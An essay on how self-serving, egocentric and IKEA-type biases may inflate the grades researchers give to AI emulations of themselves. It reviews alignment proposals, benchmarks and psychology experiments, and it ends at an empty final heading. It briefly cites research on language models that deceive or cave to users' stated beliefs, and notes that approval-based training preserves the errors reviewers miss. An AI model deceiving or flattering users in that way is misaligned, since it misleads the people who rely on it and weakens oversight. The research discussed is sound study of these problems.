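# Self-serving and egocentric bias when people grade work attributed to themselves

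## The problem of asking researchers to grade imitations of themselves

Self-serving bias is the tendency to judge oneself and one's own work more favourably than the evidence supports. Egocentric bias is the related tendency to rely too heavily on one's own point of view, so that an idea close to one's own seems clearer or more likely than it would to someone else. Both matter wherever people grade their own work, and AI has added an odd new case. Developers can now build a system that imitates a particular researcher, and that researcher is the obvious person to judge its output.

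### Emulations and their originals

An emulation is an AI system that tries to produce what one particular person would have produced. The original is the living person it imitates. *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, an online essay on AI safety, uses both words, but the emulation it describes is far beyond present technology. That program keeps learning about a person, from behaviour and even from brain recordings, until it works like a copy of their mind. Today, people give a language model someone's papers, notes or survey answers and have it respond as that person would.

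Some people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, want to use emulations of researchers to speed up the work. In *What if we just simulate a bunch of alignment researchers*, johnswentworth argues that simulated researchers should do no worse than the real ones would have, and can run faster than real time. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research* says an imitation would probably level off at or below human ability, but still expects large gains because one can run as many copies as the hardware allows. It therefore urges researchers to start recording their document histories, screens and meetings as training data. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that it is safer to have a model predict the most useful things a human would write, because a model that predicts what an AI system would write may reproduce an unsafe system.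 Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) is a related proposal, but it aimed for a system with predictable limits rather than a copy of a named person.

The promise of doing no worse holds only if the emulation is faithful, and faithfulness is hardest to check where it would be most useful. johnswentworth imagines prompting a model for a post from the year 2050. The purpose is to learn things nobody has worked out yet, so the model has to go well beyond existing writing. There is no real post to compare the result with, so someone has to read it and judge whether it is faithful.

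Sometimes a benchmark can replace human graders. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods against ten known faults of language models, such as deception and caving to a user's stated beliefs, and scored every method automatically. Experienced researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the ten faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, although the humans had no chance to revise theirs. The agents were not imitating anyone, and the scores did not depend on anyone's opinion. But the paper version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), limits the finding to faults that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and much of alignment research does not deal with such faults.

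Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, call a task fuzzy when it has no clear criteria for success and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. A typical example is deciding what test results imply about a model's behaviour in the world. They argue that human judgement is systematically flawed on some of these tasks, as it was when nineteenth-century physicists accepted a luminiferous aether. They also point out that when developers train a system on human approval, the errors that survive are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. If the reviewer is the researcher being imitated, the surviving errors will be the ones that researcher misses.

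Still, the researcher being imitated seems to be the best human grader available. Researchers know their own field and method, and they can tell where the argument in a half-finished paragraph is heading, while an outside reviewer would have to reconstruct it. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) relied on this reasoning in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, when they asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses about puzzles from the scientists' own preprints. They call authors "the most informed—and most motivated—judges" of such ideas. The study collected 25,139 usable sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists, and 99.7% of authors confirmed that the software had extracted the puzzle and its context correctly, which few other people could have checked.

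Motivation, though, can bias the grade in either direction. An original may want the emulation to do well because it carries their name, or badly because it competes for their job. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* expects the first, predicting in the voice of a future emulation that "my original would be strongly rooting for the more competent emulation". That may help relations between the two, but it makes the original a less reliable grader. People also tend to overvalue what they have built themselves (the IKEA effect), and the original has at least supplied the material for the emulation. Finally, if the original and the emulation have the same gap in their knowledge, they have a shared blind spot, and the original cannot see the errors the emulation makes because of it.

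The survey by Bao and colleagues hints at a bias toward one's own ideas. Scientists were more willing to pursue an AI hypothesis the closer it was to their own, in a statistical model that controlled for their ratings of its novelty, feasibility and probability. They also rated closer hypotheses as more feasible and probable but less novel. These results are only suggestive, because a hypothesis close to a scientist's own may really be more feasible if, as is likely, the scientist had chosen a feasible one. Everyone surveyed also knew that the hypotheses came from AI, so the survey can't separate their response to the idea from their response to its source.

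The instruction "grade this" is also ambiguous, since it can ask whether the text is what the researcher would have written or whether it is good. The researcher is as close to an authority as anyone can be on the first question, but is only one expert among several on the second. A researcher who thinks "yes, that is exactly how I would put it" has learned something about the imitation's fidelity, but may well record it as a mark for quality.

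### How benchmarks score simulated scientists

Most current attempts to score a simulated person avoid the problem by not asking anyone for a grade. For example, *MirrorMind* (2025) introduces Sci-Twin, a benchmark built from 200 authors sampled at random from OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work, with between 30 and 60 publications collected for each. Each simulated author answers 16 questions. Half ask whether the author has worked on a given concept, with closely related concepts as decoys. The other half show summaries of ten candidate papers and ask which one the author wrote next. Every answer is checked against the publication record, so the scientists don't have to grade anything or even know about the benchmark.

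Using the language model Qwen3-14B, the MirrorMind system answered 72.0% of the concept questions correctly and picked the right next paper 49.3% of the time. Without any stored memory of the author, the same model scored 62.4% and 37.4%. These scores would presumably be higher with the models of late 2026. *MirrorMind* presents the gain as a step towards reproducing how a scientist thinks and reasons, which seems generous. Random guessing would find the next paper 10% of the time, and the model finds it 37.4% of the time with no memory of the author, so a large part of the score probably comes from the recent papers supplied with the question and from people's tendency to stay on their topic. A correct answer also doesn't show that the next paper was worth writing.

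*MirrorMind* also includes one small test with human judges. The team built agents for 15 scholars and generated research ideas with and without them. Human researchers compared the two in random order, without knowing which was which, and chose the personalised ideas 60% of the time. The paper describes the judges only as human researchers, so they may or may not have been the scholars whose agents produced the ideas. If each of 15 judges made a single choice, 60% is nine out of 15, and chance alone would produce a result at least that high about 30% of the time. The test is also a poor measure of imitation, because the system had selected ideas the scholar would probably overlook.

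Like Sci-Twin, other benchmarks grade against the record. *MUSES* (2026) gives a retrieval system a researcher's past papers, has it rank the existing literature, and checks the ranking against what the researcher cites in the next paper they lead. Ordinary people have no publication record, and *Who are you?* (2026) lists standard questionnaires and economic games among the measures that developers of AI "clones" have used. In the largest such comparison, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built simulations of individuals from their answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to the people and their simulations. Across 164 outcomes, the average correlation between the two was only about 0.20. The simulations' accuracy was 0.748, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.734 for the same language model with no information about the person.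 Some simulated researchers are not based on a real person. In *PersonaScienceBench*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test AI agents by having them work with simulated scientists assembled from lists of attributes, and state that this does not make any of them a likeness of a particular real researcher.

Comparing an emulation's output with a researcher's publication record avoids the researcher's self-serving bias, but it only tests the emulation on past work. A benchmark can show that a system would have predicted a researcher's 2025 paper, but it cannot grade an argument the researcher has never made. The alignment proposals would use emulations to produce such new arguments, so the researcher is again needed as a grader.

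### Three labels for one text

When a researcher grades a page written by their emulation, the mark may depend on whether the page is labelled "you wrote this", "your emulation wrote this" or "someone else wrote this". There is no good reason to assume that the first two labels have the same effect. "You wrote this" gives the researcher the credit and the embarrassment of authorship. "Your emulation wrote this" might have some of the same effect, since the system learned from the researcher's work. It might equally have the opposite effect, because the author is a machine and because a good result makes the researcher a little easier to replace.

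A finding from Bao and colleagues fits the second possibility. Senior scientists were less willing than junior ones to pursue the AI hypotheses, although they rated the hypotheses no lower for novelty, feasibility or probability when seniority was measured by citations. But no group saw the same hypotheses under a human name, so the reluctance could have other causes, such as a fuller research agenda. A clean experiment would attach each of the three labels at random to the same text and compare the marks. Most of the older psychology concerns the first and third labels. It applies to emulations only to the extent that people respond to "your emulation wrote this" as they do to "you wrote this", which would need to be tested.

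Bias can cause level error, which means rating one's own work too high or too low overall, and it can reduce ordering accuracy, which is how well a grader ranks items by quality regardless of the level of the marks. An original who adds two points to everything the emulation writes has a large level error but may still rank the emulation's drafts perfectly. The extra points do no harm when the original is picking the best of the emulation's ten drafts, but they can reverse the answer when the original is deciding whether a draft beats a colleague's or clears a fixed bar.

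Even disinterested experts rank research poorly, so the standard for comparison should be modest. Bao and colleagues examined 26,731 conference submissions and found that independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The usual way to stop a label from distorting grades is blinding, which means hiding from the rater who or what produced each item. *IdeaTaste* (2026) illustrates current practice. Eleven reviewers scored 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half real papers from 2026, without knowing the source. The study also recorded how often reviewers judged a document to be AI-generated, which matters because blinding achieves little if raters can work out the source. Those reviewers had only general signs of machine writing to guide them. A researcher grading an imitation of themselves would also see their own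 pet phrases and favourite examples, which could reveal the source.

### An illustrative model of the rating

A toy model helps to keep these influences apart. It is an illustration, with invented numbers, and no one has fitted it to data:

rating = quality + a × (belief that it is mine) + b × (resemblance) + error from gaps in knowledge

Belief and resemblance run from 0 to 1. The term with *a* is the label effect, the change in a rating when raters are told, or guess, that the work is their own. The term with *b* is the resemblance effect, the change in a rating because the work resembles the rater's own, whatever its label. The last term covers what the rater does not know, including shared blind spots.

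Let a = 1 and b = 2, ignoring the knowledge error. Output A has quality 6 and a resemblance of 0.9 to the original's work, while Output B has quality 7 and a resemblance of 0.2.

| Condition | Rating of A | Rating of B |
|---|---|---|
| A labelled as one's own, B as another's | 8.8 | 7.4 |
| Label term removed | 7.8 | 7.4 |
| No labels, but the rater guesses (belief 0.8 for A, 0.1 for B) | 8.6 | 7.5 |

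Output A is worse but scores higher in every row. Blinding shrinks its lead from 1.4 points to 0.4, but the remaining lead comes entirely from resemblance and still ranks A above the better output. Once the rater starts guessing the source, A regains most of the lead it lost.

With the label term removed, A still wins if 0.7 × *b* is more than the one point by which B is better, which happens when *b* exceeds about 1.43. If *b* is 1 instead, A wins by 7.9 to 7.2 with labels, but B wins by 7.2 to 6.9 once the label term is removed, so blinding works. But if the rater guesses as before, A wins again, by 7.7 to 7.3. A trial that did not record raters' guesses could therefore make blinding look ineffective when the raters were not really blind.

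The model treats belief and resemblance as separate variables, but a rater who sees no label will guess whose work it is largely from resemblance. Blinding is therefore likely to be weakest when the emulation is most faithful. Developers train an emulation to resemble its original, and if *b* is above zero, every gain in likeness raises the marks the original gives, even when quality stays the same. A team that tracked progress by those marks would see them rise steadily but could not tell whether the work had become better or only more like the original's.

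If a researcher is good at the job, work that resembles theirs is more likely to be good on average, so a sensible grader would give resemblance some weight. *b* should measure only the weight beyond what is reasonable. The effect of being told "Your emulation wrote this" probably needs its own coefficient, which could be negative.

None of the quantities in the model is easy to measure, but experiments can separately vary the label, the work's resemblance to the rater's own, and the rater's chance of guessing whose work it is. Whenever people grade work that is or might be theirs, researchers can then ask how much of the bias disappears when the label is removed, how much remains because the work still resembles the rater's own, and how much returns because the rater guesses whose it is.

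## The IKEA effect, or overvaluing what one has built

The IKEA effect is the tendency to value an object more because one has assembled it oneself. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012), in *The IKEA Effect*, named it after the furniture company whose products arrive in pieces, and measured it by having people bid on things they had just made. It matters for emulations because the person being emulated may help build the emulation by choosing its training material, writing its prompts or correcting its drafts. A researcher who has done that work may rate the result too highly, and will know about the work whether or not the page is labelled.

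### Boxes, origami and Lego

The first experiment used plain black IKEA storage boxes, which leave no room for personal taste. Norton and colleagues paid 52 people at a university $5 each, and had some of them assemble a box while the others inspected one already assembled. Everyone then bid for their box. The experimenters drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the box at that price. Under this rule, a version of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, the best strategy is to bid what the box is worth to you, because the bid decides whether you buy but not what you pay. Someone who values the box at 50 cents but bids 80 may have to buy it for 70.

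Builders bid $0.78 on average and non-builders $0.48, a premium of 63%. Builders also liked their boxes more, rating them 3.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.5 for non-builders. People can reasonably value a thing more because they made it, so these differences aren't necessarily a mistake.

The origami experiment, with 106 people in a student centre, added outside judges. One group folded a paper crane or frog from an instruction sheet and bid on it. A second group bid on the same pieces without knowing who had made them or what the makers had bid. A third bid on cranes and frogs made by two research assistants with long experience of origami. The makers bid 23 cents for their own work, while the second group bid 5 cents for it. The third group bid 27 cents for the experts' pieces, which was not significantly more than the makers bid for their own.

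The makers might still have known that their cranes were worth little to anyone else. To test this, Norton and colleagues had 14 more students fold a crane, bid on it, and estimate what the average student at their university would bid. They bid 19 cents and expected others to bid 21, about four times what outsiders had bid in the main experiment. So the makers had apparently misjudged what the crane was worth to other people, as well as growing fond of it. Misjudgment is a worse problem for grading than fondness, because a grader can set fondness aside when asked what a neutral reader would think, but will still answer wrongly if they have misjudged the text. The sample was tiny, though, and since the same people gave both numbers, they may have based one on the other.

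In the third experiment, 118 students took part in pairs, each with a different Lego set of 10 to 12 pieces. Some received the set ready-built, some built it, and some built it and then took it apart. Each student bid on both sets, and the higher bidder for each paid their own bid and took the set home.

| Condition | Average bid for own set | Average bid for partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-built | $0.32 | $0.26 |
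| Built | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Built, then taken apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

Only the builders bid significantly more for their own set than for their partner's. Taking the set apart removed most of the difference, although anyone who won it could have rebuilt it quickly. These bids are harder to interpret than the bids for boxes, because bidders in this kind of auction benefit from offering less than the set is worth to them and from guessing what the other person will do.

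The last experiment used storage boxes again. Of 39 people, some assembled the whole box and the others had to stop two steps before the end. Those who finished bid $1.46, while those who stopped bid $0.59, although they had all the parts and little work left to do. People who described themselves as do-it-yourself types tended to bid more overall, but there was no sign that finishing mattered more to them. Norton and colleagues concluded that labour makes people value a thing more only when the labour succeeds.

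### Why building raises the price

Norton and colleagues started from effort justification, the idea that people come to value things they have put effort into. Effort can't be the whole explanation, because the unfinished boxes and dismantled Lego had taken effort too. Ownership, which tends to raise the price people put on things, doesn't seem to explain the result either, because the students who dismantled their Lego had handled it for longer than the builders and still bid less.

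Mochon, Norton and Ariely (2012), in *Bolstering and Restoring Feelings of Competence via the IKEA Effect*, proposed that people value what they build as proof of their competence. In their first experiment, with 75 people, those who built a Lego car bid $1.20 for it, while those who received it ready-made bid $0.57. Builders were also prouder of the car and more eager to show it off. Once the analysis controlled for those feelings, building no longer significantly predicted the bids. Builders were also in a better mood, but mood did not explain their bids. However, people rated their pride after bidding, so a high bid may have led some of them to report more pride.

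The second experiment is better evidence, because it manipulated the need to feel competent. Before building or inspecting a storage box, 119 students wrote an essay about either their most important value or one they had ranked ninth. Writing about an important value is a standard way to satisfy people's wish to think well of themselves. Builders bid more than non-builders after writing about the ninth value (72 cents against 46), but not after writing about the most important one (49 cents against 58). This fits the competence explanation, but the difference between the two essay groups only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05). In two further experiments, people who had struggled with hard maths problems were more likely to choose furniture that needed assembly (58% against 33%, and 74% against 27%). Those results concern the wish to build, so they are little evidence of how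 people judge what they have built.

Sarstedt, Neubert and Barth (2017), in *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication*, found the effect again in Germany but explained it differently. Students who assembled a rubber-band bracelet bid €1.65 for it, while those who chose a ready-made one and wrote about it bid €0.29, though each group had only 19 people. The builders felt much more strongly that the bracelet was theirs. This feeling, known as psychological ownership, accounted for part of the difference in bids, but pride did not. The study used a different pride scale, which asked about general feelings such as confidence and fulfilment, so it may have missed pride in the bracelet itself.

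Three more groups in the same study believed that a start-up might put the best designs into production. Participants who finished their bracelets bid €2.06, those interrupted halfway by an assistant bid €1.53, and those who had to take their bracelets apart bid €0.66. Only the last group bid significantly less than the first. The study thus supports the finding about dismantled work but does not clearly support the one about unfinished work.

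*Selected Contributions to Psychological Ownership Research in Consumer Behavior* (Barth, 2019) reprints the bracelet study alongside an experiment in which people designed a thermos mug and then saw other customers' comments. Negative comments lowered the price people said they would pay, but people felt just as strongly that the mug was theirs. If the same holds for research, showing an original an outsider's criticism before they grade might lower an inflated mark, even if they stay attached to the work.

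Evidence from children complicates all of these explanations. In *When and how does labour lead to love?*, Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood (2018) had children make foam monsters and rate them against identical ones. Five- and six-year-olds raised their ratings more for the monster they had built, while three- and four-year-olds showed no significant difference. Holding a monster or drawing a picture of it did not have this effect. In a second study of 128 children, with a preregistered analysis (one fixed in advance), children valued a monster no more after attaching ten pieces than after attaching five. In a third, children still favoured their own monster after the experimenter told them they could not keep it. Marsh and colleagues suggest that people treat what they make as an extension of themselves.

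These results count against effort and legal ownership as full explanations, but not decisively. Attaching five more pieces of foam takes little effort, and the children may have enjoyed it. A child who can't take a monster home may still feel that it is theirs, and Sarstedt and colleagues measured that feeling. This feeling of ownership currently looks like the best-supported explanation, and competence may be one source of it.

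### How large the effect is

Pelled (2023), in *When labor leads to persuasion*, combined 55 studies with 5,454 participants. Across the 45 that measured valuation, the average effect was 0.57 standard deviations. If valuations follow a bell curve, about 72% of builders value the object more than the average non-builder does. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the published record, and a standard correction for this reduced the effect to 0.38, which lowers the 72% to about 65%. Results also varied widely, and some studies found little or no effect. Some studies compared two groups of builders who had done different kinds of work, so the average doesn't reflect only the difference between building and not building.

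Across the 13 studies that measured psychological ownership, it predicted the size of the IKEA effect. Feelings of competence and pride did not, but only four studies measured those.

Pelled also sorted the studies by whether the product was physical or digital and whether people could customise it. The effect was largest for physical products with no customisation, such as the storage boxes (0.75). For digital products it was 0.63 with customisation and 0.29 without, which was not clearly different from zero. The difference between the two narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058). For objects that people had 3D-printed, often by doing little more than pressing a button, the effect was 0.34, also not clearly above zero. An emulation's answer is a digital product, and an original who types one line to get it has done about as much as someone who starts a 3D printer.

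### Work made with AI

People seem to value what they make with AI less than what they make alone. Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, asked 250 adults in the United Kingdom to recall one creative work of each kind and rate both on seven-point scales. The works made with AI scored lower on quality (4.92 versus 5.38), creativity (4.48 versus 5.36) and effort (3.86 versus 5.39). An earlier study of 201 Americans found nearly the same gap in creativity.

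The study had no outside judges, so it can't establish whether AI help stops people from overrating their work. Someone who gives their AI-assisted story 4.9 is still overrating it if strangers would give it 4. The participants also chose which works to recall, and people may turn to AI for projects they care less about.

Other recent work measures psychological ownership, which is only indirect evidence about grades, although Pelled's results suggest the two are connected. Research summarised in *Vibe Interventions* (2026) suggests that people who call themselves the author of an AI-written text do not always feel that it is theirs. Having more influence over the text strengthened their sense of ownership, but personalisation alone did not. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) reports that personalised AI undermined writers' sense of ownership. An emulation is about as personalised as an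 AI system can be, so these findings suggest that likeness alone won't make the original feel that the emulation's output is their own work.

Steering the system may not be enough to create a sense of ownership either. In the experiment in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), every group that prepared with AI felt less ownership of the result than the group without it, although AI improved the quality of the preparation. Ownership was weakest among people who chose which questions to pursue while the AI wrote much of the content. A researcher who questions their emulation and collects its answers has a similar role. However, *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) cites a finding by Joshi and Vogel that people who wrote longer prompts for AI-generated fiction kept more of their sense of ownership. In its own experiment, people felt less ownership of goals an AI had written for them, even when those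 goals were better. The paper cautions that telling people the goals came from AI may have lowered the ownership they reported, which would be a label effect.

### When the original has helped to build the emulation

A person who first sees an answer when it is finished has put no work into it, so the IKEA effect should add little or nothing to the grade they give. They may still overrate the answer because they are told it is theirs, but that bias doesn't depend on having worked on it.

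Choosing the training material is a harder case, because the work goes into the system rather than any particular answer. In the nearest parallel, a condition in Marsh and colleagues' second study, some children built one monster and received a different one as a reward. Valuations rose less for the reward monsters than for the built ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08). This leaves open whether a researcher who spent a month assembling an archive for their emulation would overrate everything it wrote afterwards. That seems quite possible, especially if a good answer would show that the month was well spent.

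Editing is the most worrying case because the editor works directly on the text, changes it to suit their own taste, and usually stops when it seems finished. Pelled argues that putting a text together is like assembling a product, because it takes time and thought and can create the same attachment. If so, a heavily edited draft is more like the customised digital products in the meta-analysis, where the effect was 0.63, than the uncustomised ones.

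A direct test would randomly assign researchers either to select and correct the material for their emulation themselves or to have an assistant do it. Outside experts would compare the assistant-built and self-built emulations blind to make sure they were equal in quality. If the researchers who did the work themselves exceeded the experts' marks by more than the other group did, the difference would be the effect of building.

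None of the experiments with boxes, origami or Lego asked people to rank several things they had made, so the experiments show level error but provide almost no evidence about ordering accuracy. The ranking is most at risk when an original has put more work into some drafts than into others, since a draft that took an afternoon of corrections may rank above a better one that needed none.

Blinding doesn't help much here, because raters remember what they made. The people who folded cranes knew which crane was theirs without a label. In the toy model of the previous section, the label effect depends on the rater's belief that the work is their own. If the original hasn't edited an answer, removing the label forces them to guess whose it is. But an original who rewrote the second paragraph yesterday will recognise it today, so their belief stays close to 1 and blinding barely lowers the mark.

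Waiting a few months might help, if the original forgets which drafts they edited. But the edits will also have made the text more like their own writing, and that resemblance will remain after they forget. The edits may also have improved the text, so a higher mark after editing isn't enough to show bias. It is simpler to have originals grade each answer before they change anything, and to have edited drafts graded by people who did not edit them.

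## Overvaluing ideas because they are called one's own

People also favour ideas they did nothing to produce if someone tells them the ideas are theirs. Gregg, Mahadevan and Sedikides (2017), in *The SPOT Effect*, named this tendency the spontaneous preference for one's own theories, and measured it with a theory about imaginary aliens. The effect is small, but the experiment isolates the effect of the label about as well as an experiment can, because the groups differed only in whose theory they were judging.

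### Niffites and Luppites

Participants imagined a distant planet with two kinds of creature, Niffites and Luppites, and read a theory that the Niffites were predators and the Luppites were their prey. Some read that the theory was their own, and the text kept calling it theirs throughout the task. Others read that it belonged to someone called Alex.

According to *Psychologists uncover a new self-serving bias* (Jarrett, 2017), participants then read seven facts, one at a time, and rated after each how likely the theory was to be true. The first few mildly supported it (for example, Niffites are bigger), while the last few counted strongly against it (for example, Luppites had been seen eating dead Niffites). A neutral reader's confidence should therefore rise a little and then fall. People told that the theory was theirs gave it up less readily than people told that it was Alex's.

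That result might only mean that people distrust Alex, so in the second experiment Gregg and colleagues compared the participant's "own" theory with one that belonged to nobody. People again thought the theory more likely to be true when it was theirs, so the bias at least partly favours oneself and is not just against a rival. Jarrett adds that the effect appeared with other names for the creatures, both online and in a lecture room, and regardless of age or gender.

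The third experiment tested Gregg and colleagues' explanation that people think well of themselves, so they expect their theories to be good, and a good theory is a true one. If so, people who flatter themselves more in general should favour their own theory more. None of the experiment's four measures of self-flattery, which included narcissism and claiming to recognise words that do not exist, predicted the size of the effect. This weakens the explanation but doesn't refute it, because a small effect is hard to measure in any one person, and a noisy measure will correlate weakly with everything.

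### Why the design isolates the label

The owners of the theory had not thought of it, chosen it or worked on it, so the effort that makes people value a box they built themselves can't explain their ratings. They also had no reputation to protect and no earlier opinion about Niffites. The theory was no closer to their own way of thinking than to anyone else's, which rules out resemblance as an explanation.

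The label also carried no information about whether the Niffites hunt the Luppites, because nobody has a track record on imaginary planets. By contrast, a good researcher who is told "you wrote this" can reasonably expect the page to be fairly good, just as they would expect any capable colleague's work to be.

Some of the measured effect could be role-playing. Having a theory usually means believing it, at least a little, so people asked to imagine having one may take that as an instruction to act like a believer, who would naturally be slower to change their mind. Reading about Alex's theory, or nobody's, carries no such instruction. Repeating the task with an owner who is explicitly undecided would help test this explanation.

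The fixed order of the facts also limits what the experiment can show. All the participants saw the supporting evidence first, so the label may have raised their opinion of the theory from the start, or only made them slower to drop it. If the label raises opinions from the start, researchers would grade every draft labelled as their own a little high. If it only makes them slower to change their minds, they would mostly overrate the drafts that open well and go wrong later.

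In a related experiment, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, people chose one of two faces and explained their choice, but in some trials the experimenters had secretly switched the faces. When people later rated the faces for attractiveness, their preferences shifted towards the one they had been led to believe they had chosen. The study measured only the difference between the two faces' ratings, so the supposed choice may have become more attractive or the other face less so. Still, acting doesn't explain the shift, because these people sincerely believed the false label and no one had asked them to imagine anything.

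### What a small effect does to a grade

Across the three experiments, the effect ranged from d = 0.23 to d = 0.34, according to the passage quoted in Improbable Research's *Introducing the SPOT effect* (2016). The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group differ from one another:

d = (average rating by "owners" − average rating by the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

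By a common convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If ratings follow a bell curve, between 59% and 63% of the owners rated the theory higher than the average person in the comparison group did, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Pelled's average for the IKEA effect was larger, even after correction for missing studies. Being told that an idea is one's own therefore seems to matter less than having built something, although the two lines of research measured different things.

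To convert d into points, suppose researchers grade a page out of ten and their grades for the same page have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The label would then add between 0.35 and 0.5 points. That is too little to lift a poor draft above a good one, but it could reverse the order of two nearly equal drafts. The toy model in the first section used a label effect of a full point, which looks too high by comparison.

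The effect could be larger or smaller in real research. It could be smaller because the participants knew almost nothing about the planet, and a label may count for less when the grader has a detailed argument to examine. It could be larger because researchers' careers can depend on their ideas, and the participants had no such stake in the Niffites.

Detecting a small effect also takes many participants. If each person sees only one label, an experiment needs about 300 people per label for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.23, and about 140 for an effect of 0.34. Each emulation has only one original, so few laboratories could recruit enough originals for such a test. Having each original grade many texts with randomly assigned labels would be more practical.

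The alien experiments help with one question from the first section, whether "your emulation wrote this" would work like "you wrote this". The participants had only a very weak link to their theory, but it still changed their ratings. An emulation trained on someone's papers has a much stronger link to that person, which makes it more likely that the emulation's label also produces some favouritism, though dislike of machine authorship could cancel it out.

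### Credit for joint work

An emulation's draft is in a sense joint work, because the original supplied the papers, other people built the model, and the model learned from millions of other writers. People are poor at dividing credit for joint work. Ross and Sicoly (1979), in *Egocentric Biases in Availability and Attribution*, separately asked each spouse in 37 married couples how the couple split responsibility for 20 household activities. For 16 of the 20 activities, the shares that the two spouses claimed for themselves added up, on average, to more than 100%.

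People also claimed too much responsibility for unpleasant activities, such as causing arguments, which is hard to explain as self-flattery. Ross and Sicoly's explanation was that people recall their own contributions more easily than their partner's. The spouses did list more examples of what they themselves had done, and those with the most lopsided lists tended to claim the most responsibility. This is egocentric bias more than self-serving bias, as the first section defines them.

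Total overclaiming grows with the size of the group. Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #40* describes research by Schroeder, Caruso and Epley in which business students estimated their own share of their study group's work. In some teams of eight or more, the claims added up to over 140%. In a team of eight, a total of 140% means that the average member claimed 17.5% when the average share can only be 12.5%, so modest individual errors add up to a large one for the group. Academic co-authors also claimed more in total when an article had more authors.

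These studies measured credit, and a person can claim too much credit for a paper while judging its quality correctly, so any effect on a grade would be indirect. An original who remembers having a similar thought, and can't see what the model took from everyone else, may come to see a good passage as essentially theirs. The label effect would then apply even though nobody had labelled the passage as theirs.

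Estimating what the others had contributed was an easy partial remedy, because students who did this first claimed less for themselves. Ross and Sicoly had similarly found that graduate students gave their supervisors more of the responsibility for their undergraduate theses after thinking about the supervisor's contributions than after thinking about their own. Originals could likewise note where else an idea might have come from before they grade it, though no one seems to have tested whether that would change their marks.

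### Employees valuing their own proposals

*The Ideator's Bias* (Fuchs, Sting and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence on real ideas with financial stakes. It uses a company's records of process innovations, meaning changes to how the company makes things, to examine how far employees misjudged the value of their own proposals. Gaskell, in *Innovators Tend To Overestimate Their Own Ideas*, reports that the company was a European car-parts supplier and that the records covered nearly 1,000 ideas. Employees overvalued 74% of the ideas and valued about 6% correctly, which leaves about 20% undervalued.

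The average error depended heavily on who had made the proposal:

| Source of the idea | Average error in its estimated value |
|---|---|
| Managers | 42% too high |
| Frontline workers | 11% too low |
| People working in groups | 37% too high |
| People working alone | 4% too high |

Fuchs and colleagues attribute this to self-efficacy, a person's confidence that they can do something well. They argue that people draw this confidence partly from their role and the group they belong to, and they support this account with interviews and four scenario-based experiments.

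Some overvaluation would occur even if nobody were biased. Employees presumably submit the ideas that look most valuable to them. An idea can look valuable because it is good or because its owner has overestimated it, so the submitted ideas will contain more overestimates than underestimates. An original who picks the best of ten drafts by their own marks will overrate that draft for the same reason. Selection can't fully explain the results at the car-parts supplier, because frontline workers there had presumably picked their best ideas too, and they undervalued them.

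Errors that vary between people do more harm than a uniform error, which would leave the ranking unchanged. With the averages in the table, a manager would estimate an idea worth €100,000 at €142,000, while a frontline worker would estimate an idea worth €150,000 at about €133,500. The less valuable idea would be ranked higher, and the worker's idea would need to be worth about 60% more than the manager's to get the same estimate. Similarly, marks from different originals can't be compared directly, even if each original ranks their own emulation's drafts well. Established researchers are the most likely to have an emulation, because they have written enough to train one, and if rank has the same effect in research as it did in this company, they will be among the more generous graders.

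The company relied on the proposers' estimates because nobody else understood the ideas as well. One manager said that even a specialist needed two days to fully understand another person's idea. The same argument supports having originals grade their emulations, but the proposers at this company got the value of their ideas wrong most of the time, despite being the best informed.

People can underestimate how original their own ideas are. INSEAD Knowledge's *You May Be More Original Than You Think* describes an experiment in which 61 students listed uses for ten household objects, such as a bucket or a shoelace, and estimated what percentage of their peers had thought of each use. The researchers then counted how common each idea was. Roberto (2020) reports in *Underestimating Our Creativity* that the students' ideas were rarer than they thought, and that two further studies had the same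 result. Ella Miron-Spektor, one of the researchers, attributes this underestimate to a belief that other people think as we do. Some of the underestimate may instead reflect a general tendency to overestimate small percentages.

An original may therefore underrate the novelty of an emulation's idea because the idea is obvious to them. That would fit the survey by Bao and colleagues, in which scientists rated AI hypotheses closer to their own as more feasible but less novel. A single overall mark could hide errors in judging both novelty and soundness, so it is safer to mark them separately.

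### Taking the label away

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) did the reverse of the alien experiments and presented people's own arguments as someone else's. In two online experiments, with 237 and 174 participants, people answered five logic problems and justified each answer. They then judged other participants' answers and arguments, but one of these was secretly their own, and for that problem the experimenters told them they had given a different answer. About half of them missed the switch. Of those, 56% in the first experiment and 58% in the second rejected their own argument. They rejected 66% and 69% of their arguments for wrong answers but only 41% and 43% of those for right ones. This suggests that thinking of work as one's own can make people rank it less accurately as well as mark it higher. However, the switch also made people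 disagree with the argument's conclusion, and disagreement makes readers stricter whoever the author is. The people who missed the switch may also have been paying less attention, since those who noticed it tended to have done well on the problems, according to Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. Hiding the source should therefore make the marks an original gives lower and possibly better ordered, but probably by less than these figures suggest when the original agrees with what the emulation has written.

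### What blinding should remove

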